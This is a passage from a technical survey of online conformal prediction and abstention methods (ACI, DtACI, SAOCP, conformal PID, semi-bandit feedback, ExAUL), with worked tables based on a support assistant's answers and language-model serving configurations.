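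Suppose the support assistant still has the ten past scores listed earlier and a target of α = 0.2. Setting γ = 0.05, ten times the value Gibbs and Candès used, makes the changes in the level easy to see. Each miss lowers the level by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01. A new product has just gone on sale, and the assistant often gives the correct reply a low probability.

| Round | Level α_t | Lowest probability admitted | Probability of the correct reply | err_t | Next level |
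|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | none (every reply) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.11 |

The first miss moves the cut-off from the ninth past score to the tenth. After two more misses, the formula puts the cut-off at the eleventh score, but there are only ten, so the set in round 5 has to contain every reply. That set can't miss, so the level starts to rise again. With a thousand past scores, the cut-off would move more smoothly. An operator would normally also replace old scores with new ones, as Gibbs and Candès did in their stock-market test, which used the latest 1,250.

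### Why the errors average out

The proof that ACI meets its target has two steps. The first shows that the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level is below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so there is no miss and the level rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the level falls. Each update moves the level by less than γ, so it can't go further than γ past 0 or 1.

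The second step adds up all the updates. Every intermediate level appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel (a telescoping sum) and only the first and last levels remain:

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ · Σ_t (α − err_t)

In the table, the level went from 0.20 to 0.11, a change of −0.09, and the right-hand side is 0.05 × (6 × 0.2 − 3) = −0.09. Dividing by γT and using the limits on the level gives

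|average error − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

The bound holds for every sequence of questions and answers, including those chosen by an adversary. With α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is about 0.018 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.18 after 1,000. The assistant's sets would therefore miss between 8.2% and 11.8% of the time over its first day, but the bound seems to allow a miss rate of 28% over the first 1,000 questions.

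The proof gives a tighter limit than the published bound on the harmful outcome, too many misses. The level can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005, so the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, however long the stream is. Over the first 1,000 questions, ACI therefore makes at most 121 misses instead of 100. The level can also rise to 1.005, which allows up to 181 fewer misses than planned. The larger number in the published bound comes from this second case, where the sets are too cautious.

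### What an average can hide

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the standard one because it applies only to average coverage over the stream. For example, if billing and technical questions are equally common, 97% coverage on the first and 83% on the second meets a 90% target. Bad periods can also offset good ones. If a long run of easy questions has pushed the level up to 1, bringing it back to 0 at γ = 0.005 takes 222 consecutive misses, or about half an hour for the assistant.

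A method can meet the coverage target without using any information about the question. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe "cheating" by returning every possible answer in 90% of rounds and an empty set in the other 10%. This achieves 90% coverage, but none of the sets is useful. ACI isn't designed to do this, but its level can swing between too low and too high, so that errors in the two directions cancel out.

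Regret is one way to detect the problem. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures it with the pinball loss. This loss is (1 − α) times the shortfall if the cut-off was too low to admit the correct answer, and α times the excess if it was higher than necessary. ACI's rule takes a gradient step on it. Suppose the correct reply always scores 0.5, the target is α = 0.1, and the system uses a cut-off of 1 (every reply) in 90% of rounds and 0 (none) in the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09 per round, while a fixed cut-off of 0.5 has no loss. At 10,000 rounds a day, the regret therefore grows by 900 a day, although the coverage is exactly right.

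### Speed against noise

The step size γ determines how fast ACI reacts and how much it fluctuates when nothing has changed. The table assumes a target of α = 0.1 and, for simplicity, that raising the level by 0.01 raises the chance of a miss by 0.01.

| Step size γ | Rounds to halve a gap | Time for the assistant | Typical fluctuation of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 100 minutes | ±0.7 points |
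| 0.005 | 138 | 20 minutes | ±1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 14 | 2 minutes | ±4.7 points |

Gibbs and Candès derived a bound on the squared error that is lowest when the step size γ is √(2d), where d is the average amount the ideal level moves per round. For the assistant, γ = 0.005 would suit an ideal level that moves by a total of 0.125 over a day. If the level drifted four times as fast, the step should be twice as large. The formula assumes that the environment switches between states according to fixed probabilities and that the scoring method never changes. It also requires d, which an operator doesn't know.

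Both real-data tests of ACI used γ = 0.005. The first was to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% coverage target. Over two-year windows, ACI's coverage varied around 90% about as much as it would if errors were independent and each had a 10% probability. With a fixed level, coverage moved far from the target for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The second test was to predict Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 US counties in 2020, with the counties ordered by time zone. Coverage with a fixed level dropped when the time zone changed, while ACI's stayed near 90%.

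The choice of score also affected ACI's coverage, which swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès measured the error in the volatility forecast in absolute terms instead of relative to the forecast. The typical size of an absolute error changes with the market, so the ideal level moved further and ACI had more to correct. A larger γ could only partly make up for that.

### Repairs from 2022 to 2024

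Bastani and colleagues designed MVP (short for multivalid prediction) to address uneven coverage between groups and the cheating strategy of alternating between full and empty sets. MVP has to reach the target coverage separately for each threshold it uses and each group of questions. The alternating strategy fails this requirement because the threshold that admits everything never misses, which puts its coverage above the target. The groups may overlap, so one question can belong to the billing, German-language and new-customer groups at once.

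MVP divides the possible thresholds into buckets, records the coverage for every combination of bucket and group, and uses these records to choose the next threshold. For a combination that has occurred n times, the coverage error is of order 1/√n, about what chance alone would produce. The guarantee for an earlier method was of order √T/n, where T is the total number of questions. For a combination with 100 of the day's 10,000 questions, the two bounds are 0.1 and 1, ignoring constants, and a bound of 1 is uninformative because coverage error cannot exceed 1. The earlier method also had to solve an exponentially large optimisation problem in every round.

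MVP's records give it a long memory, which is a disadvantage under drift. In simulations, Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, found that MVP worked well in a stable environment but barely adapted to a changing one. Their proposal, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), addresses the choice of step size by running eight copies of ACI in parallel, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128, and using a weighted average of their levels.

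Each copy's weight depends on its recent pinball loss. Suppose the target is 0.1 and the correct reply would have been in the set at any level up to 0.04. A slow copy still at 0.10 excludes the correct reply, and its loss is 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054. A fast copy already at 0.02 includes it in a somewhat larger set than necessary, and its loss is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. With the recommended settings, this round reduces the slow copy's weight by 14% and the fast copy's by less than 1%. DtACI then redistributes a thousandth of the total weight equally among the eight copies, which keeps every weight above zero so that the slow copies can regain influence when conditions settle.

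Gibbs and Candès proved that over every period of a chosen length, DtACI's average loss is close to that of the best moving level, with a gap that depends on how far this level moves. The operator doesn't need to know the speed of drift. In one simulation, where the changes in the data were small, then large, then small again, DtACI adjusted its average step size each time. AgACI, a related method by Zaffran and colleagues that gives old and recent losses similar importance, increased its step late and never reduced it. In a stable environment, AgACI and MVP did slightly better than DtACI. DtACI also loses ACI's exact long-run average error rate unless its settings shrink over time, although the resulting bias was negligible in the cases Gibbs and Candès examined.

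DtACI's guarantee applies to periods of one length, which the operator has to choose in advance. Bhatnagar and colleagues designed SAOCP (strongly adaptive online conformal prediction) to achieve low regret over periods of every length at once. It starts a new copy of a simple learner in every round and gives it a lifetime equal to a constant times the largest power of two that divides the round number. If the constant is 8, a copy started in round 15 lasts 8 rounds, one started in round 12 lasts 32, and one started in round 16 lasts 128. Because a new copy starts every round, some active copies after an abrupt change have learned only from data since the change. The number of active copies grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

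Each copy divides its learning rate by the square root of the sum of its squared past gradients, so its steps shrink as gradients accumulate. With a target miss rate of 0.1 and ten misses in 100 rounds, that sum is 10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01 = 9, and the learning rate is divided by 3. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which presents an R package for these methods, contrasts SAOCP with DtACI, whose copies have different step sizes and remain active throughout. SAOCP's regret over every interval of k rounds is of order √k, up to logarithmic factors, and its coverage is approximately right. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested it on time-series forecasts and on image classification under drift, and obtained smaller prediction sets and better coverage over short windows than with earlier methods.

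Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, took their design from the controllers that keep a machine's speed or temperature steady. It has three parts:

- The proportional part moves the score cut-off itself after each hit or miss, instead of the level α_t. The cut-off can then rise gradually above the largest past score, where ACI would have to jump to an unlimited set.
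- The integral part adds a correction that grows with the total surplus of misses so far.
- The third part, a "scorecaster", forecasts the next score from trends and seasons. If the support assistant does worse every Monday, the cut-off can rise before Monday's errors arrive.

A poor scorecaster can make the sets unnecessarily large, but long-run coverage still holds because the integral part eventually overrides the scorecaster. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, electricity demand, market returns and temperature. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines PID control with expert aggregation. Like DtACI and SAOCP, it weights forecasters that run in parallel.

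All these methods are designed for changing data, but a constant step size causes problems when the distribution is stable. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that, with independent draws from one fixed distribution, ACI-type updates with a constant step produce empty or all-inclusive sets infinitely often. This happens because a long enough run of misses will eventually occur, and each miss still moves the cut-off as far as it did on the first day. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the cut-off converges to the right value in this setting, and average coverage still approaches the target even when an adversary chooses the data.

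The steps mustn't shrink too fast. A version of the telescoping argument limits the average error to roughly 1/(γ_T · T), where γ_T is the last step. With steps of 1/√t, this bound is 0.01 after the assistant's first 10,000 questions and keeps falling, but with steps of 1/t it stays at 1, which guarantees nothing. Even steps of 1/√t shrink to 0.001 after a hundred days, and the assistant would then need almost two hours to halve a gap opened by a sudden change. The same work still reports better and more stable results with decaying steps on real time series, which lie between data from a fixed distribution and data chosen by an adversary.

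### Coverage as an equilibrium, and its relation to regret

The telescoping proof relies on very little that is specific to prediction sets, and *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) generalizes it. A sequence of settings is in gradient equilibrium if the average gradient of the loss tends to zero. For the pinball loss, the gradient in each round is α − err_t, so equilibrium means the average error tends to α. Gradient descent with a constant step size reaches equilibrium whenever its settings stay bounded or grow slowly enough.

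The same principle can remove overall bias from confidence scores. Add an offset b_t to each raw confidence c_t, and update it by

b_{t+1} = b_t + γ(y_t − c_t − b_t)

If the offset starts at zero, it stays between −1 and 1, so the telescoping sum limits the difference between mean corrected confidence and accuracy to 1/(γT). For γ = 0.005 and a day's 10,000 answers, the difference is at most 0.02 for any sequence of outcomes. This guarantee is much weaker than calibration, as the earlier example of a day's answers in three bins showed. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* leaves full calibration for future work.

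Something has to keep the settings from drifting too far, and in ACI the unlimited and empty sets do this. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) gives a simple example in which nothing does. A linear loss has the same nonzero gradient at every setting, so the average gradient can never reach zero. The paper's main result connects gradient equilibrium to Blackwell approachability, the theory of steering the average outcome of a repeated game towards a target set. Foster also used that theory in his 1999 calibration proof.

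*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that low regret, a standard guarantee for gradient descent methods such as ACI, ensures correct coverage when the data are independent draws from one distribution, but not when an adversary chooses them. If the adversary always places the correct answer's score just above the cut-off, every set misses, yet the pinball loss is almost zero, so regret is low and coverage is 0%. Correct coverage does not ensure low regret either, since the cheating strategy has correct coverage and high regret.

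A stricter measure, swap regret, does correspond to coverage at each threshold. It measures how much the system would have reduced its loss by replacing one threshold with another every time it used it, for instance using 0.30 wherever it had used 0.38. The cheating strategy has high swap regret because replacing its all-inclusive threshold with a moderate one would have reduced the loss. The 2025 work also extends ACI to overlapping groups. The threshold becomes a sum of adjustments, one for each group the question belongs to, and each outcome changes only those adjustments. This provides coverage for each group with an update almost as simple as the original, but without MVP's guarantee for each threshold.

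### Sets, claims and abstention in language models

For multiple-choice questions, or a support assistant with a list of standard replies, ACI applies as in the six rounds above. Free text has no list of all possible answers, and even where a list exists, showing all of it doesn't help the user. An operator could treat an unlimited set as a signal to hand the question to a person. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, instead cap the set at the largest available score. A capped set can miss the correct answer, so the level can keep falling, and their proof of long-run coverage needs an extra condition to prevent this.

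For longer answers, a threshold can decide which individual claims to keep. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, split each answer into claims, give each claim an uncertainty score, and keep those below a cut-off. Suppose a reply contains three claims:

- refunds take five days (uncertainty 0.1)
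- the return label is in the e-mail (0.3)
- return shipping is free (0.6)

If the second claim is false, any cut-off below 0.3 leaves only true claims, so the reply's score is 0.3. With ten past replies and a target of α = 0.2, the split conformal formula uses the second-smallest of their scores. An adaptive version would set err_t to 1 whenever the assistant kept a false claim, and would lower the cut-off after each error. The lowest cut-off would leave an empty reply, which can't contain a false claim.

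Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one cut-off for answers about inventions and landmarks together. It met the target overall but was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. They reduced the imbalance by predicting from each prompt how strict the cut-off should be. "Adaptive" in their title refers to adjusting the cut-off to each prompt. They calibrate only once, rather than updating after each answer.

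For abstention, the corresponding rule raises the confidence threshold after each wrong answer shown and lowers it slightly otherwise:

τ_{t+1} = τ_t + γ(err_t − α)

Here err_t is 1 only if the assistant showed a wrong answer, so α limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, whereas selective risk is their share of the answers shown. If α is 0.05 and the assistant answers half of its 10,000 questions, 500 wrong answers make a selective risk of 10%. The guarantee is also one-sided. Showing every answer doesn't force an error, so during a good period τ can fall far below 0 and then take a long time to return, unless it has a floor at 0. An operator may instead update τ only after shown answers, to control selective risk directly, but once τ is above every score, no more labels arrive and τ stays there.

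### Frozen thresholds when only the serving setup changes

The changes in serving configuration that Doula and Mühlhäuser audited can make a threshold fail. Suppose a model gives three replies probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the threshold is 0.25, so the set contains the first two. Halving the sampling temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the second reply drops out. If that reply was correct, the set now misses it, even though the model and the ranking have not changed.

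The audit covered four datasets and twelve configurations, which combined three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. The table compares the earlier MMLU-Pro coverage figures with those for two other datasets. All figures are averages over the eight models, and the target was 90%. The deployed configuration used 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5.

| Dataset | Calibrated on the same configuration | Average over the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
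|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, though the worst configuration fell short for six of the eight models. Changing either precision or temperature alone caused failures. Pooling calibration data from all twelve configurations didn't solve the problem, and coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 68.6%. Doula and Mühlhäuser also calibrated each configuration separately and used the most conservative of the twelve thresholds. This brought coverage back to the target in nearly every case but made the prediction sets larger.

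They didn't test ACI, but its proof suggests how much it could help. At the average mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro, a frozen threshold gives the assistant 2,610 more misses a day than planned. If ACI used γ = 0.005 and its level was 0.1 when the configuration changed, it would make at most 21 more misses than planned in total, however long the new configuration lasted. It might have to show very large sets to do so, and experiments would be needed to find out how large. The tests of ACI, DtACI, SAOCP and conformal PID described above used stock prices, vote counts, other time series and images. According to Doula and Mühlhäuser, conformal studies of language models typically calibrate and evaluate under one fixed setup.

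The limit of 21 also assumes that someone reports after every question whether the set contained the correct reply. With 60 labels a day, and updates only when a label arrives, halving a gap at γ = 0.005 would take more than two days, compared with 20 minutes under full feedback.

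## Learning only from answers that were shown, 2000 to 2026

When the support assistant withholds an answer, nobody finds out whether that answer was right. The threshold for showing answers therefore affects what the operator can learn as well as what customers see. If it is too high, the operator never gets the feedback that would show it should be lowered.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced the simplest form of this problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992) and analysed it in *Apple Tasting* (2000). A learner accepts or rejects apples one at a time. Tasting an accepted apple reveals whether it was good, but the quality of a rejected apple stays unknown. Accepting a bad apple and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes.

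Missing feedback on withheld answers can lead to more mistakes. Suppose the assistant answers exactly one kind of question correctly, and the operator doesn't know which. Under full feedback, the operator could withhold everything until the first right answer appeared, and the only mistake would be withholding that answer. If withheld answers stay unchecked, that plan never finds the right kind. The operator could instead withhold each kind of question 99 times and show the answer the hundredth time. Among 10,000 questions, at most 100 kinds can appear 100 times, so the operator shows at most 100 wrong answers and withholds at most 99 right ones. The total is just under 200 mistakes, or 2√T for T questions.

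That plan uses no randomness, but nearly all the known learners for richer problems made random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) describes the first widely applicable learner that doesn't. If one of the candidate rules is always right, the learner makes at most about √(L · T log T) mistakes, where L measures the complexity of the set of rules.

Armstrong's selected-model test of MARGIN ran into the same difficulty: models that the coordinator seldom chose kept outdated corrections.

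### The abstention trap

An operator who aims to control selective risk can update τ after each shown answer and leave it unchanged after an abstention. The abstention threshold rule given earlier instead counts each abstention as a round without an error and lowers τ by γα.

The table shows both versions with α = 0.2 and a large step of γ = 0.1. Both start at τ = 0.80, and the assistant never gives a score above 0.95.

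| Round | Score | Answer | Abstentions skipped | Next τ | Abstentions counted as no error | Next τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | wrong | shown | 0.88 | shown | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.92 | wrong | shown | 0.96 | shown | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | withheld | 0.96 | withheld | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | withheld | 0.96 | shown | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.85 | right | withheld | 0.96 | withheld | 0.90 |
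| 6 | 0.93 | right | withheld | 0.96 | shown | 0.88 |

After round 2, the first version never shows another answer. A realistic step size only delays this. With γ = 0.005 and α = 0.1, 34 wrong answers in a row move τ from 0.80 past 0.95. If a faulty release made every answer wrong while the scores stayed high, this would take about five minutes. Repairing the release afterwards would leave τ unchanged.

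The second version recovers, but its target still limits wrong answers as a share of all questions instead of the answers shown. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong at every score, so the scores carry no information. With α = 0.1, the threshold moves up and down until the assistant shows a third of its answers. That meets the target exactly, but the selective risk is 30%. The first version would end up showing nothing, which is the only way to keep the error rate among shown answers within 10% when the scores are uninformative.

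Prediction sets avoid this dilemma, because the system can record an empty set as a miss without a report from anyone.

### Prediction sets when the correct answer may stay hidden

Partial feedback causes a different problem for sets. If the set leaves out the correct reply, the customer can say that none of the replies fits, but the system doesn't learn the correct reply or its score.

**One reply at a time.** In *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback*, Wang and Qiao (2024) assume that during learning the system offers a single randomly drawn reply and learns only whether it was correct. They correct for the hidden answers with inverse-probability weighting. Suppose the system draws its reply to the earlier question using the probabilities 0.50 for "refund", 0.41 for "exchange" and 0.09 for "warranty claim". If "exchange" is correct, the system offers it 41% of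 the time and then counts the label 1/0.41 ≈ 2.44 times. The average count is 0.41 × (1/0.41) = 1, the same as if the system always saw the label.

Wang and Qiao use the weighted labels to train the model and to adjust a separate threshold for each class, here each standard reply. The sets therefore have to reach the coverage target for "warranty claim" as well as on average. Under certain conditions, including independent draws from one distribution, the coverage error for each class shrinks at a rate of 1/√T. The method is weakest on rare replies, because a correct "warranty claim" is revealed in only 9% of cases and then counts 11 times. Customers also get more wrong answers when replies are chosen at random. If the three probabilities are accurate, a random reply is right 43% of the time, compared with 50% for "refund".

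In **semi-bandit feedback**, the questions are independent and the system learns the correct answer only if the set it showed contains it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, give the example of document retrieval, where a user can point to the right document only if the system has listed it. They warn of a feedback loop if the system ignores its misses. Suppose an operator wants 80% coverage and regularly refits the threshold on the latest questions whose correct answer was shown. The first threshold leaves out the lowest-scoring 20% of correct answers. The second is fitted only to the other 80%, leaves out the lowest-scoring fifth of those, and covers 64%. The third covers 51%.

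Their algorithm prevents this with three rules:

- After a miss, it records the current threshold in place of the unknown score. The exact score doesn't matter as long as the record has the right number of low scores.
- It adds a safety margin of √(ln T / t) to the estimated miss rate in round t.
- It starts with sets that contain everything and never lowers the threshold once it has raised it.

For T = 10,000 and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the margin exceeds 20 percentage points for the first 230 questions, so the assistant would show every reply. After 1,000 questions the margin is about 10 points and the sets miss about 10% of the time, and that miss rate rises to about 17% by the end of the day. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold never rises above the ideal one, so coverage meets the target in every round, not just on average. The regret is of order √(T log T), but the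 theorem requires a loss that varies smoothly with the miss rate, so set size cannot be used as the loss.

The third rule depends on a stable stream. If a new product lowers the scores of correct replies, the threshold would have to fall, but the algorithm can't lower it.

Ge and colleagues also tested ACI with semi-bandit feedback. When ACI recorded only the visible scores, its record became biased and coverage fell short. A version that moves the cut-off directly uses only whether the set missed, so it keeps its long-run coverage. But it was very sensitive to the scale of the scores, and it performed much worse when the researchers used the model's raw outputs instead of probabilities. Their own algorithm kept its coverage on image classification, document retrieval and setting reserve prices in auctions. Each of the three methods they compared it with either missed the coverage target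 or had higher regret.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, by Yang, Kim and Park, drops the assumption that questions are independent. An adversary may choose each question based on the system's earlier decisions. The method treats a grid of thresholds as the arms of a bandit problem, a repeated choice in which the learner normally sees only the loss of the option it picked. Here, the feedback on one threshold also gives information about others. If the prediction set contains the correct reply, that reply's score shows which other thresholds would have included it. If the set misses the correct reply, every stricter threshold would have missed it too.

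With α = 0.1, the main part of the loss is 0.19 for a hit and 0.91 for a miss. The loss also includes a small bonus for tighter sets, which vanishes on long streams. Yang and colleagues derive a bound on the miss rate from the learner's regret. A learner with low regret can't do much worse than the threshold 0, which admits every reply and never misses. Since each miss adds 0.72 more loss than a hit, such a learner can't miss often.

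The same comparison shows that the guarantee is one-sided. As the bonus vanishes, low regret pushes the miss rate towards zero instead of 10%, so the sets are larger than the target requires. At the lengths Yang and colleagues tested, the sets stayed moderate in size, and the results were comparable to those of Bastani and colleagues' MVP, which had full feedback.

*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs even less information. It chooses among several ways of building a set and receives feedback only on whether the chosen set succeeded and what it cost. In one example, a ride-sharing platform decides which drivers to ask about a trip. It finds out whether any of them took the trip, but not which other drivers would have.

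They apply the ACI update to a control variable κ, which acts as a price on success:

κ_{t+1} = κ_t + γ(err_t − α)

In each round the system picks the option with the lowest value of cost − κ × (chance of success), using optimistic estimates for options it has rarely tried. Misses raise κ, which makes the system more likely to pick safer, higher-cost sets.

Suppose the assistant has ten standard replies and α = 0.1. Showing the most probable reply covers 70% of questions, and showing the top three covers 92%. If the penalty for showing replies is the share shown, the two options have penalties of 0.1 and 0.3 and are equally good at κ = 0.2/0.22 = 0.91. Around that value, the system alternates between them, showing three replies 91% of the time and one reply otherwise, which gives 90% coverage with an average of 2.8 replies per question. The cheating strategy described earlier would need an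 average of nine.

Standard bandit methods would clip κ between a minimum and a maximum. Clipping breaks the telescoping sum behind ACI's guarantee because it discards part of the record of past errors. Gollapudi and colleagues instead leave κ unclipped. Their system shows everything when κ reaches an upper limit, so it can't miss, and shows nothing when κ falls to zero or below, so it is certain to miss.

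The average miss rate then approaches α at a rate of 1/√T for every sequence of questions. With n options, the total loss exceeds that of the best policy by about √(nT), ignoring logarithmic factors, but this guarantee holds only if the questions are independent draws from one distribution. Earlier results show that no comparable guarantee on loss is possible when the questions can change arbitrarily, even with full feedback.

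An assistant that writes free text has no action that is certain to succeed, except perhaps handing the question to a reliable person. The method also counts showing no answer as a failure, so an operator who uses abstention to avoid errors needs a different method.

### ExAUL: thresholds as arms

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, by Lee, Jung and Park, presents ExAUL, a method that directly targets selective risk. In an earlier version, *From Bandit Regret to FDR Control*, they called the method ExSUL and referred to selective risk as the false discovery rate.

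ExAUL keeps a weight for each of H thresholds, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. In each round, it draws a threshold with probability proportional to its weight and shows the answer if the score is at least that high. Scores stay below 1, so the system always abstains when it draws the threshold 1. After showing an answer, it learns whether the answer was right.

The loss combines abstentions and errors, and λ sets the weight on errors:

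loss = (a + λd) / (1 + λ)

| Outcome | a | d | Loss with α = 0.1 and λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer shown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | 1 | α | 0.109 |
| Wrong answer shown | 0 | 1 | 0.990 |

Lee and colleagues set λ = √T, which is 100 for one day of the assistant's questions.

**A cautious loss.** Showing an answer has a lower expected loss than abstaining if its chance of being wrong is below α + 1/λ. This test applies to each group of answers separately, while selective risk is an average over all shown answers, so the threshold with the lowest loss can be much stricter than the target requires. In the earlier table of the assistant's day, the three bins had error rates of 60%, 35% and 10%, and the overall error rate was 20%. With α = 0.2, showing every answer would meet the target exactly, with a total loss of 1,980. Showing only the top bin would reduce the total loss to 1,317,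 so ExAUL's weights would move towards a threshold that withholds 3,000 answers and has a selective risk of 10%.

Several thresholds lead to the same decision in any given round, so the system learns about all of them from one outcome. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. The system learns the loss of every threshold at or below the answer's score if it shows the answer, and of every threshold above the score if it abstains.

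The system divides each unlocked loss by the probability P that it would unlock that group of thresholds, plus a small constant ε. It then lowers the weights:

weight ← weight × exp(−η · loss / (P + ε))

Dividing by P makes up for the rounds in which the group stays locked, as in Wang and Qiao's method. The constant prevents extreme values when P is tiny. It comes from Gergely Neu's bandit algorithm Exp3-IX, where IX stands for implicit exploration.

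Here is one round with five thresholds, equal weights and a score of 0.6. The step size η is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, both much larger than in practice so that the changes are visible.

| Threshold | Decision at score 0.6 | Probability before | After a wrong answer | After an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | show | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.203 |
| 0.25 | show | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.203 |
| 0.50 | show | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.203 |
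| 0.75 | abstain | 0.200 | 0.235 | 0.195 |
| 1 | abstain | 0.200 | 0.235 | 0.195 |

Suppose the system draws a threshold of 0.50 and shows the answer, which is wrong. The three lowest thresholds have a combined probability of 0.6, so the estimated loss is 0.990 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 1.414, and each of their weights falls by a factor of exp(−0.2 × 1.414) = 0.754. The chance of showing the next answer with a score of 0.6 drops from 60% to 53%. If the system draws 0.75 instead, it abstains, and the two highest thresholds have an estimated loss of 0.109 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.218. The chance of showing the next answer with that score then rises from 60% to 61%. A right answer has zero loss and leaves all the weights unchanged.

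Plain Exp3-IX would update only the threshold it drew. After the wrong answer, the probability of drawing threshold 0.50 would drop to 0.114, but the probabilities of drawing thresholds 0 and 0.25 would each rise to 0.221, even though those thresholds would have shown the same wrong answer.

ExAUL could extract even more information from a shown answer. The answer reveals the loss of all five thresholds, because the loss of an abstention doesn't depend on whether the answer was right, but the algorithm updates only the three thresholds at or below the score.

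The system gets out of the trap because it underestimates the loss from showing answers when the assistant rarely shows them. P is then small compared with ε, while the loss from abstaining stays at 0.109. Suppose again that 30% of answers are wrong at every score and α = 0.1. The two estimated losses are equal when P is about 0.6 times ε. With a thousand thresholds and T = 10,000, the recommended ε is 0.013, so the assistant would keep showing roughly 0.8% of its answers, or 76 a day. Those answers would reveal any improvement in the model. Until it improved, 30% of them would be wrong.

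**From regret to selective risk.** Let N be the number of answers shown and W the number of those that are wrong. The excess over the target is V = W − αN. Before the division by 1 + λ, permanent abstention costs 1 + λα in every round. The learner pays the same when it abstains, nothing for a right answer and λ for a wrong one. Its total therefore exceeds the total for permanent abstention by

λW − (1 + λα)N = λV − N

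Regret compares the learner with the best threshold, which does at least as well as permanent abstention. It follows that

V ≤ ((1 + λ) · regret + N) / λ

This holds for any learner and any sequence of questions. With unlocking, the regret is of order √(T ln H), the same as under full feedback. The regret of plain Exp3-IX has an extra factor of √H, which is about 32 for a thousand thresholds.

The guarantee is weak over short runs, however. If the assistant answers half of its questions and the operator wants the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, the theorem allows a selective risk 25 percentage points above the target for a one-day run and 2.5 points above it for a hundred-day run. The one-day guarantee is not useful for an assistant that is wrong only 20% of the time when it answers every question. The guarantee also weakens as the assistant answers fewer questions, because the excess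 is spread over fewer answers.

The next table sets ExAUL beside the methods for prediction sets.

| Method | Questions | What the system learns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Qiao | Independent draws | Whether the one reply it offered was correct | Coverage for each class, with an error of order 1/√T |
| Ge and colleagues | Independent draws | The correct answer, if the set contains it | Coverage in every round with high probability; regret of order √T |
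| Yang and colleagues | Any sequence | The correct answer, if the set contains it | Average miss rate at most about α in the long run |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | Any sequence for coverage, independent draws for cost | Whether the set succeeded, and its cost | Average miss rate approaches α; extra cost of order √(nT) |
| ExAUL | Any sequence | Whether the shown answer was right | Wrong answers exceed α times the answers shown by at most order √T |

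### ExAUL in four environments

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large collections of factual questions, with answers from GPT-5.4 and from LLaMA 3.1, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. They scored each answer by its consistency with five other sampled answers. GPT-5.4-nano, rather than users, labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers to Natural Questions.

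The table shows the selective risk after a stable stream of 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, with a target of 0.20. The last method received the correctness of every answer, including the withheld ones.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0.282 | 0.448 |
| Exp3-IX, without unlocking | 0.246 | 0.344 |
| ExAUL | 0.181 | 0.199 |
| Full feedback | 0.166 | 0.172 |

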